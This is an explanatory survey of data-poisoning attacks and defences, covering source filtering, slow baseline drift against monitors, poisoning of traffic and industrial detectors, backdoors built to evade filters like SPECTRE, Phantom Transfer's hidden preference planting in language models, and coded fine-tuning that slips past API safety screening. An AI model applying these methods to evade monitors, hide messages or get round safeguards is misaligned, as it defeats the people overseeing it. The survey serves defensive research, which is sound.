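*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter for untrusted records. The operator groups the records by source, such as a device, an account or a firmware version. For each group, the operator trains one model with the group and one without it, and tests both on trusted data. If the model trained without the group does better, the operator removes it from the data.

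This applies RONI's test to whole sources. The combined effect of a source's records is easier to see than that of a single record, and the email provider would need to retrain only about 20 times to test its 20 networks.

If the operator has no trusted data, the method splits each source's records at random between training and evaluation. To test a source, it removes that source's records from both halves. Baracaldo and colleagues showed why in a small simulation with 200 legitimate points, whose true class boundary was at 0, and 30 poisoned points from one source. The poison moved the model's boundary to 2.84, and removing it from the training half brought the boundary back to −0.20. Yet measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the poisoned points in the evaluation half still agreed with the poisoned model. Removing the poison from both halves raised accuracy from 82% to 93%, which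 exposed the source.

They also simulated a network of devices under two known attacks and report that their filter outperformed an improved version of RONI. The test conditions favoured the filter because compromised devices sent only poisoned data and honest devices sent none. An attacker who controls a real device could mix poison with useful data, so that removing the device would do more harm than good. The published rule also removes a group if doing so improves accuracy at all. A clean source that makes almost no difference to accuracy could therefore be removed by chance nearly half the time, so an operator would need to require a minimum improvement.

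### Official guidance and its limits

All this depends on provenance records that an attacker can't forge. NSA's joint guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025), addresses that need. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) says the NSA issued it with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance sets out ten steps, beginning with a check that sources use trusted, reliable and accurate data, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*. It also recommends secure infrastructure and digital signatures to verify trusted revisions, according to CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025).

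A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file. If anyone alters the file later, the code no longer matches. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* proposes cryptographic checks of this kind for training data, and similar protection for the training software and the finished model. These measures are a strong defence against anyone changing data in storage or in transit. But a signature proves only who signed the data. A hacked sensor that still holds its key will sign false readings, and a user can sign a false spam report.

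An attacker can also defeat a comparison of sources by spreading the poison across many accounts. Suppose an attack reduces accuracy by five percentage points on a trusted test set of 5,000 messages. If one account sent all the poison, removing it corrects 250 answers. If 100 accounts contributed equally and their effects add up, removing any one of them corrects two or three, which is less than the ordinary variation between retrained models. If the accounts are spread across networks, the attack can look just like a phishing campaign that has reached everyone. The operator can regroup the accounts by creation date or address range, but this works only if the attacker's accounts share a trait that honest accounts lack. Baracaldo and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can't compromise every source.

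A compromised trusted source is worse, because other sources are judged against its data. If poison enters the trusted test set, the filter may remove honest sources that contradict the attacker's false labels. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) examined five defences that rely on supposedly clean data and found their performance sensitive to how clean that data really was. *SAGE* reports one case in which a single poisoned image among 100 trusted ones made a detector do worse than its random baseline.

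## Can a patient attacker shift what the monitor regards as normal?

An attacker can also corrupt the monitor's baseline without breaking into a trusted source. Most monitors update their baselines from data they have already accepted, so the data accepted today affect what the monitor will accept tomorrow.

Suppose the email provider accepts a day's mail if its volume is at most 10% above the average of the previous 30 accepted days. If that average is 10,000 messages, the limit is 11,000, and a sudden jump to 12,900 would cause an alarm. An attacker who adds 1,000 junk messages on the first day stays within the limit, but raises the average to 10,033 and the next day's limit to 11,037. If the attacker adds enough junk to reach the limit every day, after 30 days the average is about 11,770 and the monitor accepts up to about 12,950 messages, so a volume of 12,900 no longer causes an alarm.

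Researchers call this a boiling frog attack, after the story that a frog will stay in a pot if the water heats slowly enough. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) uses the name for attacks on network coordinate systems, which predict the delay between computers. Discarding every batch that raises an alarm doesn't prevent the attack, because it can succeed without any batch raising an alarm.

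### Poisoning a network-traffic detector

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that looks for unusual traffic across a whole backbone network. The data gave the traffic volume on each of 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week.

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the volumes vary most. Traffic on many links rises in the day and falls at night, so a few shared patterns describe most of the variation. The detector treats these patterns as normal and measures what is left over:

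residual = ‖(y − ȳ) − P(y − ȳ)‖²

Here y is the list of current volumes, ȳ is the list of averages, and P keeps only the part that fits the normal patterns. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, loads only the links along one route. It fits none of the patterns, so the residual is large and the detector raises an alarm.

To prevent the alarm, the attacker sends chaff along the same route in the weeks before the attack. If the chaff makes the traffic on that route vary enough, PCA adds the route's pattern to the normal ones at the next retraining. The later flood then leaves only a small residual. The chaff has to vary because the detector subtracts the average, which would cancel a constant stream. Chaff of size c sent in a random share p of the intervals adds p(1 − p)c² to the variance, and this amount is greatest when p is one half.

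An attacker who can see the traffic can raise its variance further by adding more chaff when the traffic is already heavy. Suppose the traffic has a standard deviation of 1 and the chaff has a standard deviation of 0.5. Chaff with random timing raises the variance to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If the chaff rises and falls exactly with the traffic, the standard deviation becomes 1.5 and the variance 2.25.

The researchers measured how often the detector missed an attack after poisoning:

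| Poisoning | Extra traffic on the affected links | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4% |
| One week | 4% on average | about 8% |
| One week | 10% on average | 24% |
| Three weeks | Rising by 5% from week to week | 50% |

The slow attack did better because each week's model learned from the previous week's chaff. The operator of a busy network might also mistake a weekly rise of 5% for ordinary growth.

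Rubinstein and colleagues also built a defence called ANTIDOTE, which replaces PCA with a method from robust statistics. PCA looks for high variance, which is calculated from squared deviations, so a few large bursts can change the result. Robust methods limit the influence of extreme values. For example, the median of 1,000 measurements hardly moves if an attacker makes 50 of them enormous. With moderate amounts of chaff, the original detector did little better than guessing, while the robust one kept a much better balance between missed attacks and false alarms. But robust methods rely on most of the data being clean. An attacker who can alter more than half the measurements can move the median as far as they like.

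*Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* examines detectors that retrain on traffic they have classified themselves, so any attack they miss enters the training data as normal traffic. This contamination harmed a deep autoencoder less than it harmed a detector based on PCA.

### How many points it takes to move a mean

For a simpler detector, we can calculate how much poison the attacker needs. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that averages n past points, accepts a new point if it lies within a distance r of that mean, and then includes the accepted point in the mean. They assume the attacker knows the current mean and can add points but can't change existing ones.

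The attacker's best move is to place each point exactly r from the current mean, in the direction of the attack that the detector should eventually accept. If the detector remembers every point, the first attack point is one of n + 1, so it moves the mean by r/(n + 1). The second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points, the total is:

displacement = r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≈ r ln(1 + i/n)

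Each point the attacker adds moves the mean less than the one before. To move the mean by a distance D, the attacker needs about n(e^(D/r) − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with D.

A detector with a fixed memory removes an old point whenever it adds a new one. Suppose it removes a point at the current mean. Every attack point then moves the mean by r/n, however many came before, and the total is:

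displacement = r × i/n

Removing a random point gives the same result on average. Removing the oldest point is worse for the defender, because the oldest points are the honest ones, which keep the mean near its original value. The table gives the number of attack points needed when n is 1,000 and no honest points arrive during the attack. The last column uses the same arithmetic and assumes that the original points lie at the original mean on average.

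| Displacement of the mean | Every point remembered | Fixed memory, point at the mean removed | Fixed memory, oldest point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1,720 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 2r | 6,390 | 2,000 | 1,160 |
| 3r | 19,100 | 3,000 | 1,670 |
| 5r | 147,000 | 5,000 | 2,670 |

A displacement of 3r is enough for the detector to accept a point 4r from the original mean.

Kloft and Laskov also tried removing the old point nearest to each new one, which should keep honest points in the memory longer. In simulations, the attacker still progressed linearly, and did so faster when each point had more features. With enough features, this rule was even less secure than removing a point at the mean.

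Keeping every point therefore gives much better protection, but it also makes the detector slow to adapt to legitimate changes in the data. Suppose the true mean moves by half of r, so the detector still accepts most of the new points. A detector that started with 1,000 points and keeps them all needs 9,000 new ones to move its mean 90% of the way to the new one, because the new points must outnumber the old by nine to one. A detector that holds 1,000 points and drops the oldest whenever it accepts a new one needs only 900.

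### An attacker with a limited share of the traffic

Honest data normally keep arriving during the attack and pull the mean back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the points, and the mean has already moved by D. Each attack point pushes it r/n further. Each honest point lies at the original mean on average, so it pulls the mean back by D/n. The two effects balance when νr = (1 − ν)D, which gives:

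maximum average displacement = r × ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the mean by at most 0.053r, however long the attack lasts. The limit rises to r at 50% of the traffic and 3r at 75%.

The formula holds only while the detector accepts the honest points. As the mean moves away from them, some fall outside the accepted distance and stop pulling it back. If honest points lie within r of the original mean, the detector would reject all of them once the mean had moved more than 2r. The attacker could then continue with much less than 75% of the traffic. But by then the detector would be raising an alarm on every honest message, and an operator would almost certainly notice.

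Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cut-off. If the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α, the operator reloads a safe earlier version of the detector and stops the updates. The maximum average displacement is then:

r × [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, this is 0.058r, only slightly more than before.

These limits matter because real attacks may need only a small displacement. The researchers collected 2,950 ordinary requests to web servers and generated 69 attacks of 20 kinds with a security testing tool. They gave the attacks the usual features of normal requests, so only the malicious content differed. A typical attack of each kind lay 0.058r to 0.179r outside the accepted region. According to the formula, an attacker would have to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to bring these attacks inside that region.

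A simulation agreed closely with the calculation. An attack predicted to require 15.2% of the traffic failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. When the attacker controlled all the new data, poisoning a detector with 250 training points never took more than about 88 points, or 35% of the size of the training set.

Whether 15% is a high barrier depends on how much traffic the site gets. An attacker could easily send the roughly 1,760 requests a day needed against a site that receives 10,000 honest ones, but would need about 176 million against a site that receives a billion.

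### Two studies of industrial detectors

An attacker may find it harder to shift a baseline when the metrics constrain one another. In a water tank, for example, the level should rise when more water flows in than out, so a false level reading may contradict the readings from the pumps and flow meters.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested this with data from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. The attacker controls one sensor and wants to report, for instance, that a full tank is nearly empty, so that the tank overflows. The detector is an autoencoder that reconstructs short sequences of readings and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. It retrains only on data that caused no alarm.

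The attacker knows everything about the detector. In one poisoning method, the attacker starts from normal readings and tests a false sequence halfway between those readings and the planned attack. If the sequence would cause an alarm, the attacker takes a smaller step. Otherwise the attacker submits it, waits for the detector to retrain, and takes the next step from there. A second method uses gradients to calculate which change in the poison would help the attacker most.

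The researchers could conceal four of the ten attacks recorded at the plant, and only after reducing their size. One of these originally reached 1.21 on a scale where normal readings ran from 0 to 1, but they could conceal it only after reducing it to 0.41. The detector missed the smaller version of another even without poisoning. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of the four attacks, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the fourth.

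Kravchik and Shabtai suggest two reasons for this resistance. The physical process ties the readings together, so poison that makes the model accept one false combination of readings also tends to cause false alarms on genuine data. The model also had few parameters, so it had little capacity to learn the attack without changing its other predictions.

A follow-up study largely reversed the result. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) tested seven attacks on water-level sensors. They concealed all seven when the detector examined sequences of two readings, and six when it examined sequences of 10 to 30.

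In the second study, the extra sensors no longer gave reliable protection. For two attacks on the first tank, the four sensors that had prevented poisoning in the first study failed to prevent it, and one or two poisoned sequences were enough when the input was shortest. Unlike the first study, the second built its attacks by applying the same kinds of manipulation to normal data, because the recorded data lacked the true readings that the false ones had replaced, and attempts to reconstruct them were too imprecise. This change may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results, although the second study doesn't test that directly.

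Kravchik and colleagues also tested ways to make poisoning harder. With longer sequences, the attacker usually had to submit more poison, and the detector's average F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. Lowering the alarm threshold also helped, and on these data it could fall to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms.

Running two detectors together had a larger effect in a test on artificial signals. For one attack, the attacker needed eight poisoned sequences to fool a detector that examined two readings, five to fool one that examined 22, and 62 to fool both at once. The original training data were only as long as ten such sequences, so this attack would take a long time. The researchers note that natural drift could undo the poison before the attack was finished.

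The two studies suggest that links between metrics make an attack harder but don't prevent it. Neither study involved a live plant, and calculating the poison took too long for real-time use. An email provider should expect less protection from such links, because no physical law connects the share of phishing reports to the length of messages.

### Slow drift and oscillation

Even if a baseline never changes, a monitor can miss drift that is slow enough. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) measured how slow the drift has to be to go undetected in four simulated walking robots. A neural network predicted each robot's next sensor readings, and detectors tracked its prediction error. Hong used 300 clean steps to set the baseline, then added synthetic drift to the readings for up to 700 steps. The drift either grew by ε at every step or oscillated between +ε and −ε with a period of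 100 steps.

For growing drift, the detection rate rose from almost zero to almost 100% over a narrow range of ε. With the main detector, this threshold lay between 0.0001 and 0.012, depending on the robot and the settings. A more accurate prediction network didn't lower the threshold, because the detector measured errors relative to their normal variation. One fragile robot could fall before any detector responded. At ε = 0.05, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, without triggering an alarm.

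None of the detectors detected the oscillating drift, even at ε = 0.5. Hong explains that the positive and negative shifts cancel out and concludes that monitors based on prediction error can't detect such drift. The results don't support so broad a conclusion, partly because the two kinds of drift differed greatly in size. At ε = 0.01, growing drift reaches 7 after 700 steps, while the oscillation never exceeds 0.01.

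Size can't explain everything, because the most sensitive setting for one robot detected growing drift that would reach only 0.07. Cancellation isn't a full explanation either, because squaring the prediction errors keeps opposite ones from canceling, and one detector checked each error individually instead of averaging them.

Oscillation is still useful against a batch monitor that relearns its baseline. Suppose a metric normally varies from day to day with a standard deviation of σ, and an attacker raises it by σ one day and lowers it by σ the next. The mean stays the same, but the variance doubles. An operator who tracks the variance should notice, since after 30 days it would be almost four standard errors above normal. But if the monitor relearns the standard deviation from these days, its three-standard-deviation alarm limit rises from 3σ to about 4.2σ. The attacker can then make a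 single jump of 4σ, which the old limit would probably have caught. The random chaff that poisoned the PCA detector similarly made large variation look normal.

### What the defences cost when the world changes

The most direct defence is to freeze the baseline. The operator compares every batch with a reference set that someone has checked, and never adds accepted batches to it. The attacker then can't widen the limits, and a CUSUM can add up small shifts from a fixed standard.

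The drawback is that legitimate change also adds up. If a metric drifts naturally by 0.05 standard deviations a day and the alarm limit is 3 standard deviations, the monitor at first gives a false alarm about once every two years. After 30 days, the rate rises to about one every 15 days, and after 60 days to one every other day. Kravchik and colleagues cite an example from the SWaT plant, where a detector trained on old data was useless on later data and the remedy was to retrain it.

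The operator can replace the reference set periodically, for example every three months. An attacker then has four chances a year to move the baseline, instead of 365 with daily updates. But somebody has to check each new set thoroughly, because it may already contain poisoned data.

As a compromise, the operator could compare over a long window, for example by comparing a metric's average over the last seven days with its seven-day average from 90 days earlier. If the days are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.53 daily standard deviations. An attack that moves the metric by 0.05 daily standard deviations a day shifts it by 4.5 over 90 days, more than eight times the standard deviation of the difference. To keep the expected difference below three times its standard deviation, the attacker has to slow down to about 0.018 daily standard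 deviations a day, and then needs most of a year to move the metric by five daily standard deviations.

Natural drift of 0.05 a day would set off the same alarm. The comparison also responds late. A business that really has changed would keep getting alarms for about three months, until the old period also included the new conditions.

Doubling the centroid detector's memory size, n, doubles the number of points the attacker needs, but it also doubles the time the detector takes to learn a legitimate change in the data.

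Limits on each source reduce the attacker's share ν instead. If the operator can hold an attacker to 5% of the accepted data, the displacement is at most 0.053r by the simple formula, slightly less than the easiest of the 20 kinds of web attack required. That margin disappears if the attacker controls two sources and supplies 10%. The limit also restricts honest sources. If a large company joins the email service and sends a fifth of all messages, a 5% cap excludes most of its mail from the baseline, so the monitor may keep flagging the company's mail as unusual.

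The operator can also wait before adding new data to the baseline. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a period such as 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, and only then updating the detector. A longer delay gives users more time to report mistakes and the operator more time to notice a slow trend before it enters the baseline. But the monitor uses the old baseline during the delay, so a new kind of legitimate message causes false alarms for at least that long.

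The cut-off on false alarms has a more serious drawback. A sudden legitimate change in the data also raises the false-alarm rate, so the detector stops learning just when it most needs to adapt. An attacker can cause the same interruption deliberately by sending harmless but unusual data until the operator turns off the updates.

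## Why can poison designed to look normal pass the filters?

A carefully kept baseline doesn't help if the poison has the same measurements as clean data. An attacker who knows how a filter scores records can search among all the records it would accept and submit the most harmful ones. In symbols, the attacker chooses a set of poisoned records P to:

maximise error(model trained on C ∪ P), subject to s(x) < τ for every x in P

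Here C is the clean data, s is the filter's score, and τ is the score at which it rejects a record.

The filter limits the harm but may not prevent it. Suppose a feature of clean records is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the filter removes every value more than 2 from the mean, including about 5% of the clean data. An attacker who adds poison equal to 3% of the original clean records, with values just inside the limit, moves the mean of the accepted data by 0.061. If the operator tightens the limit to 1, the filter removes 32% of the clean data, and the attacker can still move the mean by 0.042.

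According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), detecting backdoored examples is an ill-defined task unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. Some defences assume that the trigger is small, and others that poisoned records look different inside the model. Filters that look for outliers assume that poison lies far from clean data, according to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022). An attacker who knows a defence's assumption can try to design poison that violates it. The harm that remains possible varies greatly between systems, so researchers have to measure it.

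### Five filters for a spam classifier

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) ran an early systematic test in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, using simple linear classifiers and five filters. Each filter was set to remove the most unusual 5% of the records with each label. The last column of the table shows how much each filter reduced the damage from one of their attacks.

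| Filter | What it measures | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Distance from the average record with the same label | Essential |
| Slab | The same distance, but only along the line joining the two labels' averages | Lowered the error by a few points |
| Loss | How badly a model trained on all the data fits the record | Lowered the error by a few points on spam |
| SVD | The part of the record that the data's main patterns don't explain | Little |
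| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | Little |

Koh and colleagues designed the poison to pass all five filters and then tested each filter separately. On 4,137 training emails from Enron, adding 3% poison, or about 124 messages, raised the classifier's error from 3% to 24%, even with the most effective filter. On film reviews, the same share of poison raised it from 12% to 29%.

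Repeating a record gets it past both the nearest-neighbour filter and the filter that compares neighbours' labels. Here six copies of a very strange message are enough. Repetition also helps against the SVD and loss filters, because a pattern that occurs often enough becomes one of the data's main patterns, and the model learns to fit it. Koh and colleagues proved that for these classifiers, repeating two distinct records, one with each label, can do as much damage as any more varied set of the same size. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't stop this, because the attacker can make small random changes to each copy.

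Repetition doesn't get poison past the two filters that use averages, because such a small share of poison barely changes an average. The attacker therefore treats these filters' limits as fixed and searches for the most harmful message that stays within them.

On some data, no poison that passes the filters does much harm. When the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, the attack barely raised the error above its normal 0.7%. Earlier work had shown that the L2 and slab filters together guarantee this for small amounts of poison. Without the slab filter, 1% poison raised the error to 4%. Koh and colleagues cite a suggestion that attacks work better when the classes are hard to separate or the records have many features. The Enron data have more than 5,000 features, one for each word counted, which may explain why the attack worked so much better there.

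The experiment favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. The poisoned emails were also lists of word counts that might not form sentences, so a person reading them might have noticed. But the older attacks Koh and colleagues tried, which weren't designed to evade filters, all failed to get past these defences. A filter's detection rate against such attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well it would catch an attacker who has planned for it.

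### Backdoors that blend in with clean images

Activation clustering and spectral signatures work only if a trained model's internal representations of poisoned and clean records form separate groups. They often do, because the model learns that the trigger alone determines the answer.

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed poison to violate this assumption. They added the trigger to some images but kept the correct labels. The trigger alone no longer predicts the label, so the model has to combine it with the rest of the picture. This weakens the backdoor, so the attacker compensates by using faint or partial triggers in the training data and a stronger one in the attack.

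The researchers tested two versions on CIFAR-10, one that blends a pattern into the whole image and one that adds small patches. In each case, 150 of the 50,000 training images had false labels. The table gives the share of those images that each of four filters removed, alongside the range for six ordinary attacks.

| Filter | Ordinary attacks | Adaptive blended trigger | Adaptive patch trigger |
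|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 6.9% | 0% |

Two of the filters missed an ordinary attack completely, so they were already unreliable. The result for SPECTRE matters most because that filter removed nearly all the ordinary poison and only 0.2% of the clean images. But when the researchers retrained the model on data filtered by SPECTRE, the adaptive patch trigger still worked 94.8% of the time.

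The attacker pays for this stealth in reliability. Qi and colleagues varied the number of correctly labelled images carrying the blended trigger and measured how often the backdoor worked:

| Correctly labelled images with the trigger | Success with no filter | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
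| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

With no filter, the attacker's best choice is to add none of these images, and the backdoor works 89% of the time. Against SPECTRE, the best choice in the table is to add 200, and the backdoor works 78% of the time. The filter therefore lowers a well-prepared attacker's success rate by about 11 percentage points. Differences of a few points are probably chance variation, because the success rate at 200 images rose after SPECTRE was applied, even though SPECTRE had removed no poison.

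Using less poison would not have been enough to avoid SPECTRE, which still removed 84% of the poisoned images when an ordinary blended attack was reduced to 50. The amount of poison still matters, though, because the adaptive attack became much easier to detect when the number of falsely labelled images rose to 1,000.

### Phantom Transfer

Poisoned images still contain a trigger that a person might see. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poison for language models with no visible trigger or false statement. It is based on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from text that has nothing to do with that preference. In earlier work, subliminal learning largely failed when the model that wrote the text and the model that learned from it were of different kinds, but the Phantom Transfer attack works in that case too.

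The attacker tells one model, the teacher, to love a target such as the United Kingdom and to answer ordinary questions concisely. The researchers used the 52,000 questions in Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset. They discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 keyword patterns for the target, or that a language-model judge found at all favourable towards it. The remaining answers look harmless. For example, one poisoned answer describes an API as "A software intermediary."

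Other models trained on these answers became more concise, as the operator wanted, but they also came to favour the target. The researchers asked each model to name its favourite thing of some kind, wording the question 50 different ways, and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never did.

Draganov and colleagues first checked that their filters worked on a standard backdoor with an odd trigger word. They then ran them on poison for four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom.

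| Filter | Standard backdoor detected | Phantom Transfer detected | Clean concise answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 100% | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Word frequency, with a clean copy of the dataset for comparison | Not tested | 4.3–5.4% | Not reported |
| Language-model judge | 100% | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
| Language-model judge told how the attack worked | Not tested | 1.4–5.8% | Not reported |

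The word-frequency filter flagged poison about as often as clean data, and the uninformed judge flagged it less often. The informed judge's rate was low partly because the researchers had already used the same model, with a description of the attack, to discard anything suspicious when they made the poison. An attacker who can run the defender's judge in advance can do the same.

The researchers tested 11 defences that act on the data, counting informed and uninformed filters separately and including a control that removes a random 10% of the answers. The table covers six of them and shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the resulting data.

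| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% removed (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, with clean copy | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Informed judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model paraphrased every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

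With 50 questions, each figure has a standard error of up to about seven percentage points, so many of the small differences mean little. Paraphrasing clearly lowered the rate for three targets, though Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. It more than halved the rate for Reagan but failed for the United Kingdom.

The researchers trained the classifier in the last row on examples of the same poison for the same four targets, an advantage no real defender would have. It still identified the right category only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five categories. It stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

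Nobody knows which features of the text carry the preference, so an operator can't yet build a metric for them. The researchers suggest that models learn common associations between subtle wording and the target during their original training. In another experiment, they altered the teacher's internal activations so that its answers openly praised the target. Those answers usually transferred the preference less well than the bland ones, a result they call confusing.

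The main Phantom Transfer experiments used datasets in which every answer was poisoned. In a separate test, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned answers, not their number. Mixing 2,000 poisoned answers with 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. The backdoors, by contrast, needed about 250 documents whatever the size of the dataset. Phantom Transfer would therefore be hard to use for an outsider who can add only a few records to a large collection, but not for a company that sells or gives away whole fine-tuning datasets.

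The effect is also hard to predict. In tests on other models, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time after training on pro-Reagan data, while Gemma-4-12B did so only 6% of the time. All the datasets asked for short answers. The researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poison.

### Records that carry a message only together

Phantom Transfer's filters could look at many records to decide what to remove, but many operators judge each record alone. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) explains a basic weakness of this approach. It studies services that let customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data. A dishonest customer may use such a service to train the model to give answers that its safeguards would normally block.

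In one attack, every training example is a harmless request with an answer the original model might well have given. A model can word the same answer in several ways, and the attacker assigns each wording a secret meaning. Fine-tuning teaches the model to choose its wording according to this code. The attacker can then decode a bland reply to get information the model should have refused to give.

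In the extreme case, poisoned records, taken individually, have the same distribution as clean ones. A filter that checks one record at a time must then flag both equally often, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, whatever threshold or judge it uses. The only evidence of the attack is in how features vary together across many records.

For example, suppose half of a company's customer-service replies end with "Thanks" and half with "Thank you", and half of them concern refunds. In the poisoned data, every refund reply ends with "Thanks" and every other reply with "Thank you". Each reply is normal, and the share of each ending and the share of refund replies are still 50%. But in 1,000 replies, the correlation between the two features would be about 32 standard errors from zero. An operator could detect that even when checking all of the roughly 500,000 pairs among 1,000 features.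 But the operator would first have to record both features, and an attacker can choose something less obvious, such as the length or style of a reply.

Davies and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where it passed the company's screening and two stricter monitors that the researchers built. Those monitors did flag earlier attacks that used a cipher or hid words in odd phrases, because the exchanges looked strange.

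This method also limits what the attacker can communicate. With four wordings, each reply can convey only one of four answers, or two bits, so the experiments used multiple-choice questions. The attack also requires a service that accepts harmless requests about harmful text, such as classifying it. Refusing all such requests would block many legitimate uses.

Draganov and colleagues later rebuilt the attack with harmless quiz questions. A language-model judge given the code removed all 1,035 coded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. This is consistent with Davies and colleagues, because a real defender would not have the code. The ordinary examples were plain multiple-choice questions, so the judge may have identified the coded ones by their format alone.

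### How much harm is left after the attacker hides

An attacker usually has to settle for doing less harm to make poisoned data look normal. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) varied this trade-off directly in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*. They attacked world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action so that a robot can plan its movements. The attacker changes the recorded outcomes of some actions in the fine-tuning data so that the robot later plans badly.

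A stealth weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the search for poison favors stealth over harm. Stealth means keeping each changed outcome about as far from the true outcome as the model's ordinary predictions are.

The defender runs a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test on the model's prediction errors over each recorded sequence of movements. Hu and colleagues tried this test on two simulated tasks with 10% of the records poisoned. A detector with a ROC AUC of 0.5 does no better than guessing.

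| Task | Stealth weight | ROC AUC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushing an object | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 0.5 | 0.550 | 8% | 6% |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Walking humanoid | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Walking humanoid | 0.5 | 0.530 | 10% | 10% |
| Walking humanoid | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |
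| Walking humanoid | 0.99 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

The detector had lost nearly all its power once the weight reached 0.5. The rates come from small samples, 50 poisoned sequences for the arm and ten for the humanoid, but the AUC follows the same pattern in both tasks.

The stealthy poison still did some harm. At a weight of 0.9, the robot arm's score fell by 8%, from 1,784 to 1,641. At 0.99, the humanoid's score fell by 11%, from 868 to 775. In a smaller test at 0.9, it fell by 40%, although results varied widely between attempts. Lower weights generally did more harm, and the detector did no better at 0.9 than at 0.99, so an attacker who knew about the detector would have no reason to use the higher weight. That attacker would do best with the lowest weight that passes, which may be 0.5 or less.

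Hu and colleagues also varied the amount of poison for the humanoid at a weight of 0.9. The losses in this table are relative to a clean score of 866.

| Poisoned records | All records | Poison share | Loss of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 1% | 3% |
| 250 | 5,000 | 5% | 15% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 10% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 20% | 63% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 5% | 38% |
| 500 | 25,000 | 2% | 22% |

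Adding clean data helped less than keeping poisoned records out. The loss was larger with 500 poisoned records among 25,000 (2%) than with 250 among 5,000 (5%). Unlike Phantom Transfer, this attack seems to depend on the number of poisoned records as well as their share.

One defence, which discards the 20% of records that differ most from the model's predictions during fine-tuning, made the damage worse. In the humanoid test, the score after poisoning was 521 without this defence and 183 with it. The researchers suspect that the poison causes the defence to discard clean records. Even if it discarded only clean records, the poison share would rise from 10% to 12.5%, which seems too small an increase to explain the lower score by itself.

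This attacker had a copy of the original model and knew how the operator would fine-tune it. The defender used standard methods that didn't account for this attack, and Hu and colleagues don't rule out that a stronger detector would work. For the robot arm, poisoning raised the average relative prediction error in the training data only from 0.080 to 0.081, but it raised the finished model's error in use from 0.080 to 0.171. An operator who monitored the error in use would have a good chance of noticing, though only after the robot had started to plan badly.

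### Secret metrics and limits on influence

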